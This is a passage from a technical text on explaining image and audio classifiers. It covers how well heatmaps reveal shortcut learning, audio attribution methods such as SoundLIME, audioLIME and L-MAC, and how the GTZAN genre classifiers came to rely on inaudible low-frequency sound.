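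They then verified that each network had learned the shortcut by adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the class paired with the shortcut. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three shortcuts.

The study tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back. It compared maps by a measure of visual similarity on which values above 0.75 count as high and values between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak. For bone age, the results were:

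| Maps compared | Desired value | Tag, gradient | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, gradient | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map and an ideal map that marks only the shortcut | High | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Shortcut and clean networks, on images without the shortcut | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Shortcut and clean networks, on images with the shortcut | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

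SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were within 0.04 of the plain gradient throughout. In the first row, the maps mark a tag fairly well when the image contains one, but not a blurred background. The second row simulates an engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut and has only clean images. If the two networks' maps look alike on those images, the engineer gets no warning. In the third row, even networks that ignored the tag produced maps that partly marked it, so a bright tag doesn't prove that a network uses it.

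Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. For classifiers with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people had been warned. The maps seem to have made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group to reject it had been warned and used a different tool, TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names.

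The conclusion was that heatmaps can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects but cannot be relied on to reveal an unknown one. Heatmaps did reveal an unknown shortcut in the horse study, but those photographs contained the tag. The test for unknown shortcuts used images without the shortcut, so a heatmap could hardly have marked it.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows, with a red patch as the shortcut. The network often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM map of such a mistake could not reveal the cause, because the patch was missing from the image. Heatmaps of the training images that most influenced the decision did reveal it.

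The conclusion is also harsher than the figures in the second row justify. A similarity of 0.37 is weak by the study's own scale, so the gradient maps of the two networks did differ on clean images. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected more broadly, in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, that the similarity measure is hard to interpret. In their toy task, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, while perfect maps scored 1.

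Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to predict from a heatmap whether the explained network used a shortcut. They trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones on pictures of simple shapes, and tested the second classifier on heatmaps from networks not used in its training. Its accuracy was 80% when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 84% to 90% on pictures that belonged to the shortcut's class but did not contain the shortcut.

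So the maps contain traces of a shortcut even when the picture doesn't, often in a form people can't see. But this only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues. The second classifier learned from maps of networks with the same kind of shortcut, and someone had to know about that shortcut to plant it. An engineer who has one finished network and doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such examples.

Newer methods audit whole data sets, but they also need a suspected shortcut to start from. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, rank the regions of an image by average attribution and compare the rankings of three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute. A region that ranks high for the first and third models but not the second may contain a shortcut.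 *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups recurring patterns in heatmaps and then intervenes on the regions they mark. It also uses sensitive attributes known in advance.

### Why a tag is easy and a blur is hard

The copyright tag was almost an ideal target for a heatmap. It was small, had sharp edges and stayed near one corner, so its relevance formed a bright spot where no part of a horse should be. It was also easy to name, cut out and paste elsewhere. Current networks learn such marks quickly. Schinagl and colleagues retrained a vision transformer on sunglasses with white circles, and it recognised 100% of such pictures after one pass through the training data.

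A colour cast, a texture or a blur has no location of its own, so no spot in the map stands out, as with the sepia photographs that LIME could not explain. Where the cue overlaps the object, the map can even look reassuring. If a sheep is highlighted, the reader can't tell whether the classifier used its shape, wool texture or colour, because one number per pixel shows only where the evidence is. Adebayo and colleagues' results for blur show that knowing the shortcut in advance doesn't solve this problem.

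Some diffuse cues are invisible to people as well. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied the share of its training images that used that setting. As the share rose, the network became worse on ordinary test images and better on test images compressed in the same class-specific way. Milder correlations of this kind already exist in ImageNet and in large collections of captioned web images. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Because such cues are spread across the image, a heatmap could at best colour all of it.

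### From a map to a measured effect

The horse and aeroplane studies suggest a procedure in which the map supplies a hypothesis and an edited input tests it:

1. **Map.** Compute maps for many images of a class, including correctly classified ones, and look for regions that recur without an obvious reason.
2. **Hypothesis.** State what the classifier might be using and what should happen if it is, for example "the tag raises the horse score".
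3. **Edited input.** Remove the suspected cue from images that have it and add it to images that don't, leaving the rest unchanged.
4. **Measured change.** Record the change in the score for every edited image, and how often the predicted class changes.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, define the effect of a cue as the score of the original image minus the score of the same image without the cue. In pictures of birds on land or water, for example, they keep the bird and replace the background. They use the raw score of the originally predicted class, which can fall a long way before the prediction changes. They discard image pairs in which the edit failed, altered other content or left conspicuous traces.

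Removing a tag and adding one test different things. If either a tag or a hurdle is enough for the classifier to answer "horse", removing the tag from a photograph that also contains a hurdle may change nothing, but adding the tag to photographs of cars would still reveal its effect. If the tag works only with grass, adding it to a street scene may do nothing, while removing it from a meadow scene lowers the "horse" score.

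Every edit also needs a control, because it may disturb the classifier in ways unrelated to the cue. Suppose removing the tag from 200 horse photographs lowers the score by 1.4 on average. If retouching an equally large patch of grass lowers it by 0.1, the tag matters. If retouching the grass lowers it by 1.3, the classifier is probably reacting to the retouching. The same comparison rules out the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found, since a tag that is bright in the map but has no effect when edited is not a shortcut.

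For a diffuse cue, the edit has to cover the whole image, and the hypothesis usually has to come from a source other than the map, such as knowledge of how the photographs were taken. One can convert all the images to grey, blur their backgrounds or recompress them at several settings, then compare how the scores change across classes. These edits are less precise than cutting out a tag. For example, blurring a background to test for blur also removes the water behind a boat, so either change could lower the score.

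## Making maps for audio classifiers

A recording can take several forms as input to a classifier, and the form determines which parts a map can mark. According to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), most explanations of audio classifiers mark stretches of the waveform, regions of a spectrogram or entries in a list of measured features.

### Waveforms, spectrograms and the mel scale

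A waveform is a list of air-pressure measurements, called samples, taken thousands of times per second. A single sample is almost meaningless, because what we hear depends on how the pressure rises and falls over many of them.

A spectrogram displays the oscillations in an audio waveform. To compute one, a program cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and applies the Fourier transform, which rewrites each window as a sum of pure tones. The strengths of the tones in one window form one column of the spectrogram. The program usually discards each tone's phase, which is the point in its cycle at which the tone starts.

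Many classifiers also convert frequency to the mel scale, which roughly follows how people perceive pitch. A common formula for a frequency of f hertz is

m = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700)

The step from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 mel, compared with about 20 for the step from 5,000 to 5,100 hertz. A mel-spectrogram merges neighbouring frequencies into bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. A log-mel spectrogram contains the logarithm of the energy in each band.

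In *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, Dumpis and Virtanen (2026) explain a network whose input is a log-mel spectrogram with 64 mel bands, computed from a window of 1,024 samples every 320 samples. The spectrogram represents ten seconds of sound with about 64,000 numbers, compared with 320,000 for the waveform. Merging frequencies into bands loses detail, so the original sound cannot be recovered exactly.

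### Where image habits mislead

A spectrogram looks like a picture, and people often explain spectrogram classifiers with methods designed for photographs. But the two axes of a spectrogram represent different things, time and frequency. Moving a dog to another corner of a photograph doesn't change its class. Moving a pattern sideways in a spectrogram produces the same sound at another time, but moving it up changes its pitch and possibly its class.

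Sounds also overlap without hiding one another. In a photograph, a pixel usually belongs to one object, but a spectrogram cell can contain energy from a voice and a guitar at once, and the cell's single attribution doesn't show which of them mattered. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) add in *audioLIME* that the parts of one sound may not be next to each other. A violin playing a note at 440 hertz also produces tones at 880 and 1,320 hertz, and other instruments can fill the gaps between them. A rectangle drawn around the violin's tones would include those instruments too.

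Silence can be evidence for what a recording contains. For example, inserting a short silence after the "s" in a recording of "slit" can make it sound like "split". But a method that compares the input with a silent reference assigns no credit to silence, just as one with a black reference assigns none to black pixels. Masking with silence also misses this evidence, because replacing silence with silence changes nothing.

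Most people cannot tell what a bright region of a spectrogram sounds like. *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that audible explanations are more intuitive for audio tasks, especially for non-experts. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) considers spectrogram maps suitable for monitoring industrial machines, because technical staff read them. An engineer who knows the frequency at which a worn bearing whines can find that frequency more easily on the spectrogram's axis than by ear.

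### Moving a map from one representation to another

The conversion from waveform to spectrogram is a calculation like any other, so it can serve as the first layer of the classifier. Backpropagation then continues through it to the waveform samples. Dumpis and Virtanen compute Integrated Gradients this way, with one attribution per sample, although their network takes log-mel spectrograms as input.

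The choice of representation also changes the path that Integrated Gradients follows. If the reference is a silent waveform, the path turns up the volume steadily from zero. Log-mel values are logarithmic, so going from 1% to 2% of full volume changes them as much as going from 50% to 100%. Much of the change in the score may therefore happen near the start of the path, where even the 50 steps that Dumpis and Virtanen used could be too few. Checking whether the attributions add up to the difference in score between the input and the reference would show whether more steps are needed.

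The same idea can explain a waveform classifier in terms of frequencies. We place the Fourier transform and its inverse in front of the classifier. The inverse restores the waveform, so the score stays the same, but we can compute the relevance of each frequency at the step between the two transforms.

A recording with only two samples, a and b, has a steady part u = (a + b)/2 and an alternating part v = (a − b)/2, so a = u + v and b = u − v. If the classifier's score is a − b, the recording is (3, 1) and the reference is silence, the samples contribute (3, −1). In terms of u and v, the score is 2v. Since u = 2 and v = 1, the steady and alternating parts contribute (0, 2). Both maps add up to the score of 2, but only the second shows that the classifier ignores the steady part.

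This trick needs a transform with an exact inverse, such as the full Fourier transform. Spectrograms without phase and mel-spectrograms have no exact inverse.

### Spoken digits and the speaker's sex

The best-known test of heatmaps for sound uses AudioMNIST, a collection of 30,000 recordings of spoken English digits. Its creators trained one kind of network on spectrograms and another on waveforms to recognise either the digit or the speaker's sex, then explained the networks with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

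For the spectrogram network that classified speakers by sex, LRP marked mostly low frequencies. This suggested that the network used the basic pitch of the voice and the overtones just above it. To test this, the researchers rescaled the frequency axis so that men's voices had roughly the pitch of women's and vice versa. Accuracy fell from about 96% to 20%.

The network usually gave the opposite answer, as the hypothesis predicts. If the strange inputs had merely reduced it to guessing, it would have been right about half the time. But rescaling the frequency axis also moves the resonances of the throat and mouth, which also differ between men and women. The experiment therefore shows that the network depends on where the energy lies on the frequency axis, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the basic pitch.

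For the waveform network that recognised digits, the researchers set 1% of the samples in each recording to zero:

| Samples set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| Random | 92% |
| Loudest | 85% |
| Highest LRP attribution | 77% |

LRP tends to give large attributions to large input values, so a map could do better than random choice just by marking loud passages. The important comparison is therefore with choosing the loudest samples, and these maps did better than that as well.

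The researchers also turned their maps into sound. In a user study they added in a later version of the paper, people interpreted the audible maps better than the visual ones. Spoken digits are a favourable case for listening, since almost anyone can recognise part of the word "seven".

### SoundLIME and the choice of filler

SoundLIME, which Mishra, Sturm and Dixon introduced in 2017, adapts LIME to sound. It divides the recording into time slices, frequency bands, or blocks limited in both time and frequency. It makes many copies of the recording, replacing randomly chosen parts with a filler, and fits LIME's weighted linear formula to the classifier's scores for these copies. Time slices show when the evidence occurs, and frequency bands show which frequencies it occupies.

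The early studies used zero as the filler. Zero means silence in a waveform, but a roughly average level in a standardised log-mel spectrogram. Replacing a quiet passage with zeros in the spectrogram can therefore make it louder.

In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (2020), Mishra, Benetos and colleagues tested how much such details matter when explaining a network that detects singing in excerpts of about 1.6 seconds. They divided each excerpt into ten time slices or ten frequency bands, and each explanation consisted of the three with the largest attributions, positive or negative.

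They first ran SoundLIME five times on each of 400 excerpts and counted how many different slices appeared in the top three across the runs. If the explanations were perfectly stable, the count would be three. The median fell to four only with about 50,000 masked copies, although an earlier test on 80 excerpts had suggested that 5,000 were enough. A second music collection gave a similar result.

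A sample of 50,000 is surprisingly large for ten slices, which have only 1,024 combinations, so each combination is repeated about 49 times on average. With a fixed filler such as zero, running every combination once would take much less computation and remove the sampling error. Random sampling makes sense for SoundLIME only when there are many more parts.

Mishra and colleagues then compared five fillers on eight excerpts, using 70,000 copies each time. In seven of the eight, no slice or band was in the top three for all five fillers. But in two excerpts divided into frequency bands, the top three bands were the same for zero and the excerpt's mean value.

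To find out which filler works best, they constructed excerpts with known answers. Each had seven slices of instrumental music and three slices of singing. The table shows how often SoundLIME found the sung slices in the 656 excerpts that the network classified correctly, along with the top three slices for one of the eight earlier excerpts, which contained singing:

| Filler | Top three slices in one excerpt (numbered 0 to 9) | Found all three sung slices | Found at least two |
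|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1, 4, 3 | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Lowest value in the data set | 4, 7, 2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 5, 4, 2 | 7.2% | 62.7% |
| Mean value in the excerpt | 5, 7, 8 | about 34% | 83.7% |
| Random noise | 1, 8, 2 | 18.4% | 80.0% |

Mishra and colleagues left out the lowest value in the data set because its explanations mostly remained unstable even with 70,000 copies.

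Picking three slices at random would find all three sung ones 0.8% of the time and at least two 18% of the time, so every tested filler beats chance. The excerpt's mean did best but still missed at least one sung slice in two thirds of the excerpts. Some of the misses may come from the network, which was trained on songs in which people sing over instruments, while the sung slices here contained only the voice. The recommendation also applies to only one network and one task, so the procedure for choosing a filler is more useful elsewhere than the filler that did best here.

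### audioLIME: instruments as input parts

Haunschmid and colleagues' audioLIME uses separated instruments as the input parts instead of rectangles. A source-separation program splits a song into tracks such as vocals, drums, bass and piano. audioLIME also divides each track into time segments, so four tracks and five segments give 20 parts. It switches parts on and off, mixes the ones left on into a new recording, and fits a linear formula as LIME does. The explanation is a set of tracks that people can listen to.

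This approach works for any classifier of recordings, whether it takes waveforms or spectrograms as input. Haunschmid and colleagues tested it on one network of each kind, both of which assign tags such as "rock" or "electronic" to songs. For 100 songs, they kept only the parts with the highest attributions and checked whether the network still assigned the same tag. The tag stayed the same more often with audioLIME's parts than with SoundLIME's, or with parts drawn at random from those that audioLIME had given positive weights. However, measuring how much of a song is kept by the number of parts may favour audioLIME, because a complete vocal track can contain much more of a song than a rectangle from its spectrogram.

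In one example, the network's tag was "female vocalist" and the top three parts were segments of a woman singing. In another, the tag was "rock" and the top parts contained drums and a distorted guitar. Haunschmid and colleagues conclude that the network has learned the right concepts for these tags, but two examples are too few to show that.

The separation program is the weak point, because it recognises only a limited number of instruments and can introduce artefacts. If it leaves traces of the singer in the drum track, the explanation may attribute the voice's influence to the drums. A shortcut that isn't an instrument, such as the hiss of one record label's old tapes, would be spread over the tracks, so no single track would represent it.

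### L-MAC: maps to listen to

Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, train a second network to select the audible evidence. Their method, L-MAC, produces an explanation as follows:

1. Compute an ordinary spectrogram of the recording, without the mel scale, and keep the phase.
2. Convert the spectrogram to the form that the classifier reads, and run the classifier.
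3. Feed the classifier's internal values from four deep layers into the second network, which outputs a mask over the ordinary spectrogram.
4. Multiply the spectrogram by the mask, restore the original phase, and convert the result back into sound.

During training, the masked spectrogram passes through the mel conversion and the classifier again. The training loss to be minimised is

λ_in × L(selected part, y) − λ_out × L(rest, y) + penalty for a large mask

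Here y is the class that the classifier originally chose, whether or not it was correct. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the classifier is confident in y. The two λ values balance the terms. The second network therefore learns to select sound that is enough for the classifier's decision and to leave out what isn't needed. The mask applies to the ordinary spectrogram, so the method doesn't have to invert a mel-spectrogram, which cannot be done.

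Paissan and colleagues tested L-MAC on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds in 50 classes, with background noise added. When the classifier received only the sound each method had selected, it made the same decision as before for 42% of recordings with L-MAC, 33% with Grad-CAM and 13% with Integrated Gradients. On mixtures of two recordings, L-MAC's figure rose to 81%. L-MAC has an advantage on this measure because its training optimises much the same thing.

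The study also asked 15 people to rate explanations from 0 to 100. The table compares L-MAC with Listen-to-Interpret, an earlier method that builds its explanations from recurring sound patterns. "Fine-tuned" means that training also rewarded masks for staying close to the original recording. The middle column shows how often the classifier's confidence rose when it received only the selected sound, measured on a larger set of mixtures of the same kind:

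| Method | Confidence rose | Average rating of five mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Listen-to-Interpret | 5.0% | 50.8 |
| L-MAC | 60.6% | 64.0 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned | 37.6% | 66.7 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned on selected recordings only | 45.9% | 67.2 |

Fine-tuning made the explanations slightly more pleasing to people but much less effective for the classifier. The ratings don't measure faithfulness, because participants saw the predicted class and judged how well the sound matched it, and also considered audio quality. An explanation that correctly revealed a shortcut, such as the hum of a particular microphone, would have received a poor rating.

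A different check is more reassuring. When Paissan and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, L-MAC's masks changed considerably, while Grad-CAM's hardly changed. ("Testing whether a map is faithful" explains this kind of test.)

### Checking maps against known event times

If a classifier detects barking, the important part of a recording should be the bark. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to compare masking methods on five tasks with known event times: detecting the word "little", detecting speech, music or dogs, and counting kick-drum hits in a sequence of ten drum sounds.

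One study divided each recording into 100-millisecond segments and made 3,000 copies, each with 20% to 40% of the segments masked. It then trained a simple model, called a surrogate, to predict the classifier's score based on which segments were present. The surrogate was a linear formula, a variant of KernelSHAP, or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

AUC measures how well a map separates segments inside the event from those outside it. It is the probability that a random segment inside the event has a higher attribution than a random segment outside it. A perfect map has an AUC of 1, and random attributions give 0.5 on average.

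The random forest did best on every task, perhaps because it can represent interactions between segments, which a linear formula cannot. For the word "little", all the surrogates came close to 1. But a random forest's attributions measure how useful a segment was for predicting the score. They are never negative, so they don't show whether the segment raised or lowered the score.

Noise worked better as a filler for the drums, while silence worked better for speech, music and dogs. The same network handled those last three tasks, so the best filler may depend on the network rather than the sound.

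Bolaños and colleagues also measured faithfulness in a common way, by how far the classifier's score fell when they masked the segments with the highest attributions. For the drums, the KernelSHAP variant came first by this measure but last when judged against the known event times. They conclude that faithfulness measures cannot replace event times.

The warning is fair, but the disagreement does not prove that the faithfulness score was wrong. The benchmark assumes that the classifier uses only the kicks. If the classifier also reacts to the other drums, a map could show this correctly and still have a low AUC. The result is also only weak evidence about standard KernelSHAP, because Bolaños and colleagues removed the constraint that ties its formula to the score of a fully masked recording. The constraint had made the results much worse.

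The marked periods for events can also be too long. Most of a drum hit's energy comes at the start, so the end of the marked period may not matter to the classifier. Counting only the first quarter of a second of each kick raised the best map's AUC to almost 1 and didn't change the order of the methods.

Finally, they planted a shortcut in a collection of emotional speech by adding a cough to every "happy" recording. Training on these recordings raised a classifier's AUC for identifying "happy" ones from 0.761 to 0.943. Maps from the random forest located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. In one example, the map for a classifier trained without coughs emphasised the word "great" but also gave the cough some importance. As with the hospital tags on X-rays, some colour on a suspicious part doesn't prove that a classifier learned a shortcut.

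A map over time can show a cough clearly because the cough is short and distinct, like the copyright tag on the horse photographs. It would do worse on a shortcut spread through the whole recording, such as the acoustics of the room.

### Integrated Gradients as a sound detector

Gradient methods can be tested in the same way. Dumpis and Virtanen created ten-second recordings with one to three household sounds, such as speech, running water or an electric shaver. They trained a classifier with labels that listed only which sounds were present, then used Integrated Gradients to find when each sound occurred. For comparison, they trained two networks that output a separate prediction for each moment. One learned from the same labels as the classifier, and the other also learned from the exact times.

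The overlap in the table is the time in both the marked period and the event, divided by the time in at least one. If an event lasts from second 2 to second 4 and the map marks seconds 3 to 5, the overlap is ⅓. The last column shows how often the highest attribution fell inside the event.

| Method | Average overlap | Peak inside the event |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 82.6% |
| Moment-by-moment network, labels only | 0.42 | 97.3% |
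| Moment-by-moment network, exact times | 0.45 | 97.9% |
| Random values | 0.19 | 28.3% |
| Loudness | 0.16 | 15.9% |

Dumpis and Virtanen conclude that Integrated Gradients comes close to the networks designed for the task. But the overlap depends on how high an attribution must be to count as marked. When they varied this threshold, the gap was much larger. The overlap for Integrated Gradients never exceeded 0.39, while the two networks reached 0.54 and 0.65.

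The loudness result is also hard to explain. The events were 15 to 25 decibels louder than the background, and no recording had more than three, so the loudest moment should fall inside the right event much more often than 15.9% of the time. The random values are therefore a safer baseline, and Integrated Gradients clearly beats them.

Low overlap doesn't always mean a bad map. The classifier recognised speech better than any other sound, but the overlap for speech was only 0.32, compared with 0.67 for the shaver. The classifier keeps only the strongest response over time for each learned pattern, so a few syllables may be enough for it to recognise speech. A faithful map would then mark only those syllables.

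### Removing frequency bands from machine sounds

Event times don't help when the evidence is a steady hum. Buck and colleagues studied a network that monitors 14 types of machine. It learns only from recordings of machines running normally and gives a high score to sounds that differ from those recordings. They divided the spectrogram into five bands, each 1,600 hertz wide, set one band at a time to zero, and recorded how much the score changed. They compared these changes with the average attribution in each band.

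A rank correlation of 1 means the map and the removal test put the bands in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The overall correlation was 0.884 for sliding-window occlusion, 0.536 for Grad-CAM, 0.530 for Integrated Gradients and 0.400 for SmoothGrad.

Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours occlusion by design, because both the map and the test remove part of the spectrogram and measure the change. The result shows that the effect of removing small patches is a good guide to the effect of removing an entire band. It is weaker evidence against the gradient methods, which measure different things.

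In a separate experiment, retraining the network without the lowest frequency band reduced its AUC for detecting faults on one set of machines from 73.5% to 63.0%, while retraining it without the highest band increased the AUC to 76.8%. On a second set of machines, removing the highest band reduced the AUC from 72% to 69%. Retraining shows which frequencies contain useful information, but a retrained network can use evidence that the original ignored, so this experiment cannot validate a map of the original.

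The results also differed widely between machines, which the averages don't show. Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.92 for toy cars but −0.25 for toy trains, where it tended to give more relevance to the bands that mattered less. A good result on one machine therefore doesn't justify trusting the same method on another.

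## Examining a music genre classifier

GTZAN is a collection of 1,000 half-minute music excerpts, 100 each of blues, classical, country, disco, hip hop, jazz, metal, pop, reggae and rock. Researchers have used it since 2002 to measure how well software recognises genre, and reported accuracies have risen from 61% to about 90%. It took several years of experiments to find out what some of these systems were using to identify genre. By changing the recordings and the classifiers, rather than using heatmaps, researchers found that some systems relied on sound too low for people to hear.

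### Repeated songs and repeated artists

The collection came without titles or artist names. Sturm (2013), in *The GTZAN dataset*, reviewed 100 papers that used it. Apart from his own, only five showed signs that anyone had listened to the music. He identified most of the excerpts and catalogued their faults. He found 50 exact repetitions and 21 other pairs of excerpts from the same recording. All 100 blues excerpts came from nine artists, and more than a third of the reggae excerpts came from Bob Marley.

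To find wrong labels, he compared the tags that listeners gave each song on the website last.fm with the typical tags of its genre. By this measure, 93 excerpts had the wrong label. He estimated that even a perfect system would agree with the labels only about 94.5% of the time, so a higher accuracy would be suspicious.

If songs by one singer are in both the training and the test data, a system can score well by recognising the singer or the sound of the studio. When Sturm put each artist's songs in only one of the two sets, the accuracy of five systems fell by 7 to 25 percentage points. The system whose accuracy fell most had been the second best of the five, but after the change its results did not differ significantly from those of two much simpler systems.

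### Do accurate systems recognise genre?

*Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition* (Sturm, 2012) tested two accurate classifiers, neither of them a neural network. One adds up the votes of 2,500 decision trees, each of which applies a single test to the sound. Its output matched 77.6% of the GTZAN labels. The other approximates a recording's features by combining those of a few training recordings, then picks the genre whose recordings give the closest approximation. Its output matched 82.0% of the labels.

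He first trained and tested both systems ten times on different divisions of the data. The first system gave 10 of the 100 disco excerpts the same wrong label every time, and the second did so for 12. Some of these errors are understandable, such as labelling a slow duet with only piano and strings "classical", but others are not. The first system always labelled ABBA's "Dancing Queen" as rock, and both always labelled "Honky Tonk Woman" by the Rolling Stones as disco.

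He then passed a country song through 90 filters and switched some of them off, much as one adjusts an equaliser. Across different settings, the first system assigned the song to each of the ten genres and the second to eight of them, often after only minor changes to the sound. People recognise country music on a poor radio, so a system that recognises genre should tolerate such changes. But Sturm reports the settings that produced each answer, so the test shows that equalisation can change the assigned genre but doesn't measure how often this would happen in practice.

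Finally, he made new music by combining four random loops from a music program. For each system, he kept one piece per genre that the system classified with high confidence. Twenty people who had correctly identified ten real excerpts listened to the 20 pieces. On average they agreed with the systems on 1.85 of them, while guessing would give 2. One piece that a system had classified as reggae contained a banjo, and 90% of the listeners called it country.

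This last test is the weakest of the three. Random combinations of loops may not belong to any genre, and a classifier that must choose one of ten labels can give them a wrong label with high confidence even if it uses sensible evidence in real songs.

### Sound below 20 Hz

In 2016, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar, in *Analysing Scattering-based Music Content Analysis Systems*, investigated a group of classifiers with reported accuracies of 81% to 91% on GTZAN. Most of them use the scattering transform, a fixed calculation that involves no training:

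1. Split the recording into 85 overlapping frequency bands and record the strength of each band at 80 moments. These are the first-layer features.
2. Apply a second set of filters to measure how quickly the strength of each band fluctuates. With both layers, there are 747 numbers for each moment.
3. Give the numbers to a support vector machine (SVM), which compares every pair of genres. The genre that wins most comparisons gets that moment's vote, and the genre with the most votes is the answer.

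The researchers worked out from the code that 12 of the 85 first-layer features come from bands centred below 20 Hz, the lower limit of human hearing. They then made three changes to find out whether this mattered.

The first was a corrected split of the data, which left out 70 repeated or distorted recordings and put no artist in both the training and test data. The random split had put 75% of each genre's excerpts into the training data. With first-layer features, accuracy was 79.2% on the random split and 55.0% on the corrected one.

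Second, the researchers replaced the SVM with a decision tree. An SVM combines all the features at once, which hides the effect of each, while a tree tests one feature at a time ("Maps for trees, kernel machines, nearest neighbours and clusters" explains how to make maps for both). They trained a separate tree on each of the 85 features. Accuracy differed clearly between the two splits, especially for the features near or below the limit of hearing. A tree that used only the 12 lowest features reached 60.4% accuracy on the random split, about the same as the first published GTZAN system, but only 22.5% on the corrected split. Guessing would give 10%.

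For the third change, they went back to the SVMs and filtered the test recordings, weakening everything below 20 Hz by at least 30 decibels. They could not hear any difference, but the classifiers' accuracy fell sharply:

| Features | Random split | Random split, filtered | Corrected split | Corrected split, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel-spectrogram | 78.0% | 39.2% | 53.3% | 30.1% |
| Scattering, first layer | 79.2% | 31.6% | 55.0% | 22.4% |
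| Scattering, two layers | 88.0% | 50.8% | 66.5% | 44.5% |
| Scattering, three layers | 83.6% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 53.2% |

These results prove that the classifiers depend on inaudible sound, but the drops in accuracy probably exaggerate how much useful information that sound contains. On the corrected split, the 12 lowest features alone gave only 22.5% accuracy, yet filtering lowered the first-layer SVM's accuracy by 32.5 points. This is probably because filtering pushes those 12 features below their usual values in the training recordings. Because the SVM compares whole sets of features, unusual values in 12 of them can also interfere with its use of the other 73. Retraining on filtered music would show what accuracy is possible without the low frequencies, but it would produce a different classifier.

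In a larger 2019 study, *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon trained 3,840 systems, one for each combination of 12 sets of features, eight learning methods and 40 samples of training data. They tested each system on the original test excerpts, on filtered versions of them, on only the excerpts by artists missing from its training data, and on filtered versions of those.

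Filtering lowered the average share of correct answers per genre by 9.8 points, and removing familiar artists lowered it by 8.5. The losses from filtering were concentrated in systems with scattering features, which lost 41% to 57% of their correct answers. No other feature set lost more than 4% on average, and some of them ignore sound below 20 Hz.

The filter's effect probably didn't come from removing real bass notes. If it had, hip hop should have suffered badly, but it lost only 5.5% of its correct answers, compared with 37.2% for jazz. For scattering features, the two changes together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues suggest that this is because songs by the same artist tend to share recording conditions. If so, the inaudible sound partly identifies the artist. Nobody has established exactly which recordings contain these inaudible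 low frequencies.

### What a frequency map would have shown

A heatmap over the 85 first-layer features could have revealed the problem early. The 12 lowest bands make up 14% of the map, and strong attributions there would have looked suspicious to anyone who knew the limits of human hearing. Making the map would require a single score to explain, such as the SVM's value for jazz against disco, because the classifier's final answer is only a count of votes.

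The same evidence is easy to miss in an ordinary spectrogram. GTZAN recordings contain frequencies up to about 11,000 Hz, so everything below 20 Hz fits into the bottom 0.2% of the picture on an evenly spaced axis, and about 1% on the mel scale. If the map had been turned into sound, as some of the methods in "Making maps for audio classifiers" do, nobody could have heard the evidence, because people can't hear frequencies below about 20 Hz.

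Neighbouring bands overlap and can duplicate each other's information, so it would be better to mask all 12 low bands together as one input part. With a silent reference, a lack of low rumble would also get no credit.

Frequency maps would not have revealed that songs and artists were repeated across the training and test data, because that fault lies in how the data was divided. The map of a test song looks normal even when the training data contains a copy of the song. Frequency maps also don't measure how much accuracy depends on a frequency band.

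The experiments, by contrast, can measure the effect of a suspected cue but cannot discover an unknown one, as Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues acknowledge. In this case the suspicion came from studying how the features were computed. For a classifier whose code was harder to read, a heatmap could have raised the suspicion, as one did for the copyright tag on the horse photographs.

### Attention maps and contribution maps

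In *Visualizing and Understanding Self-attention based Music Tagging*, Won, Chun and Serra (2019) drew two kinds of map for a network that tags music with words such as "rock", "female" or "quiet". The network's convolutional layers describe the sound at each moment, and two attention layers then combine these descriptions across an excerpt of about four seconds.

The first kind of map shows the attention weights of the last layer. These maps consistently marked the loudest passages, even in excerpts that the network tagged "quiet" or "no vocal". Won and colleagues conclude that attention weights show which parts of the audio the network attends to, but not why it assigns a tag.

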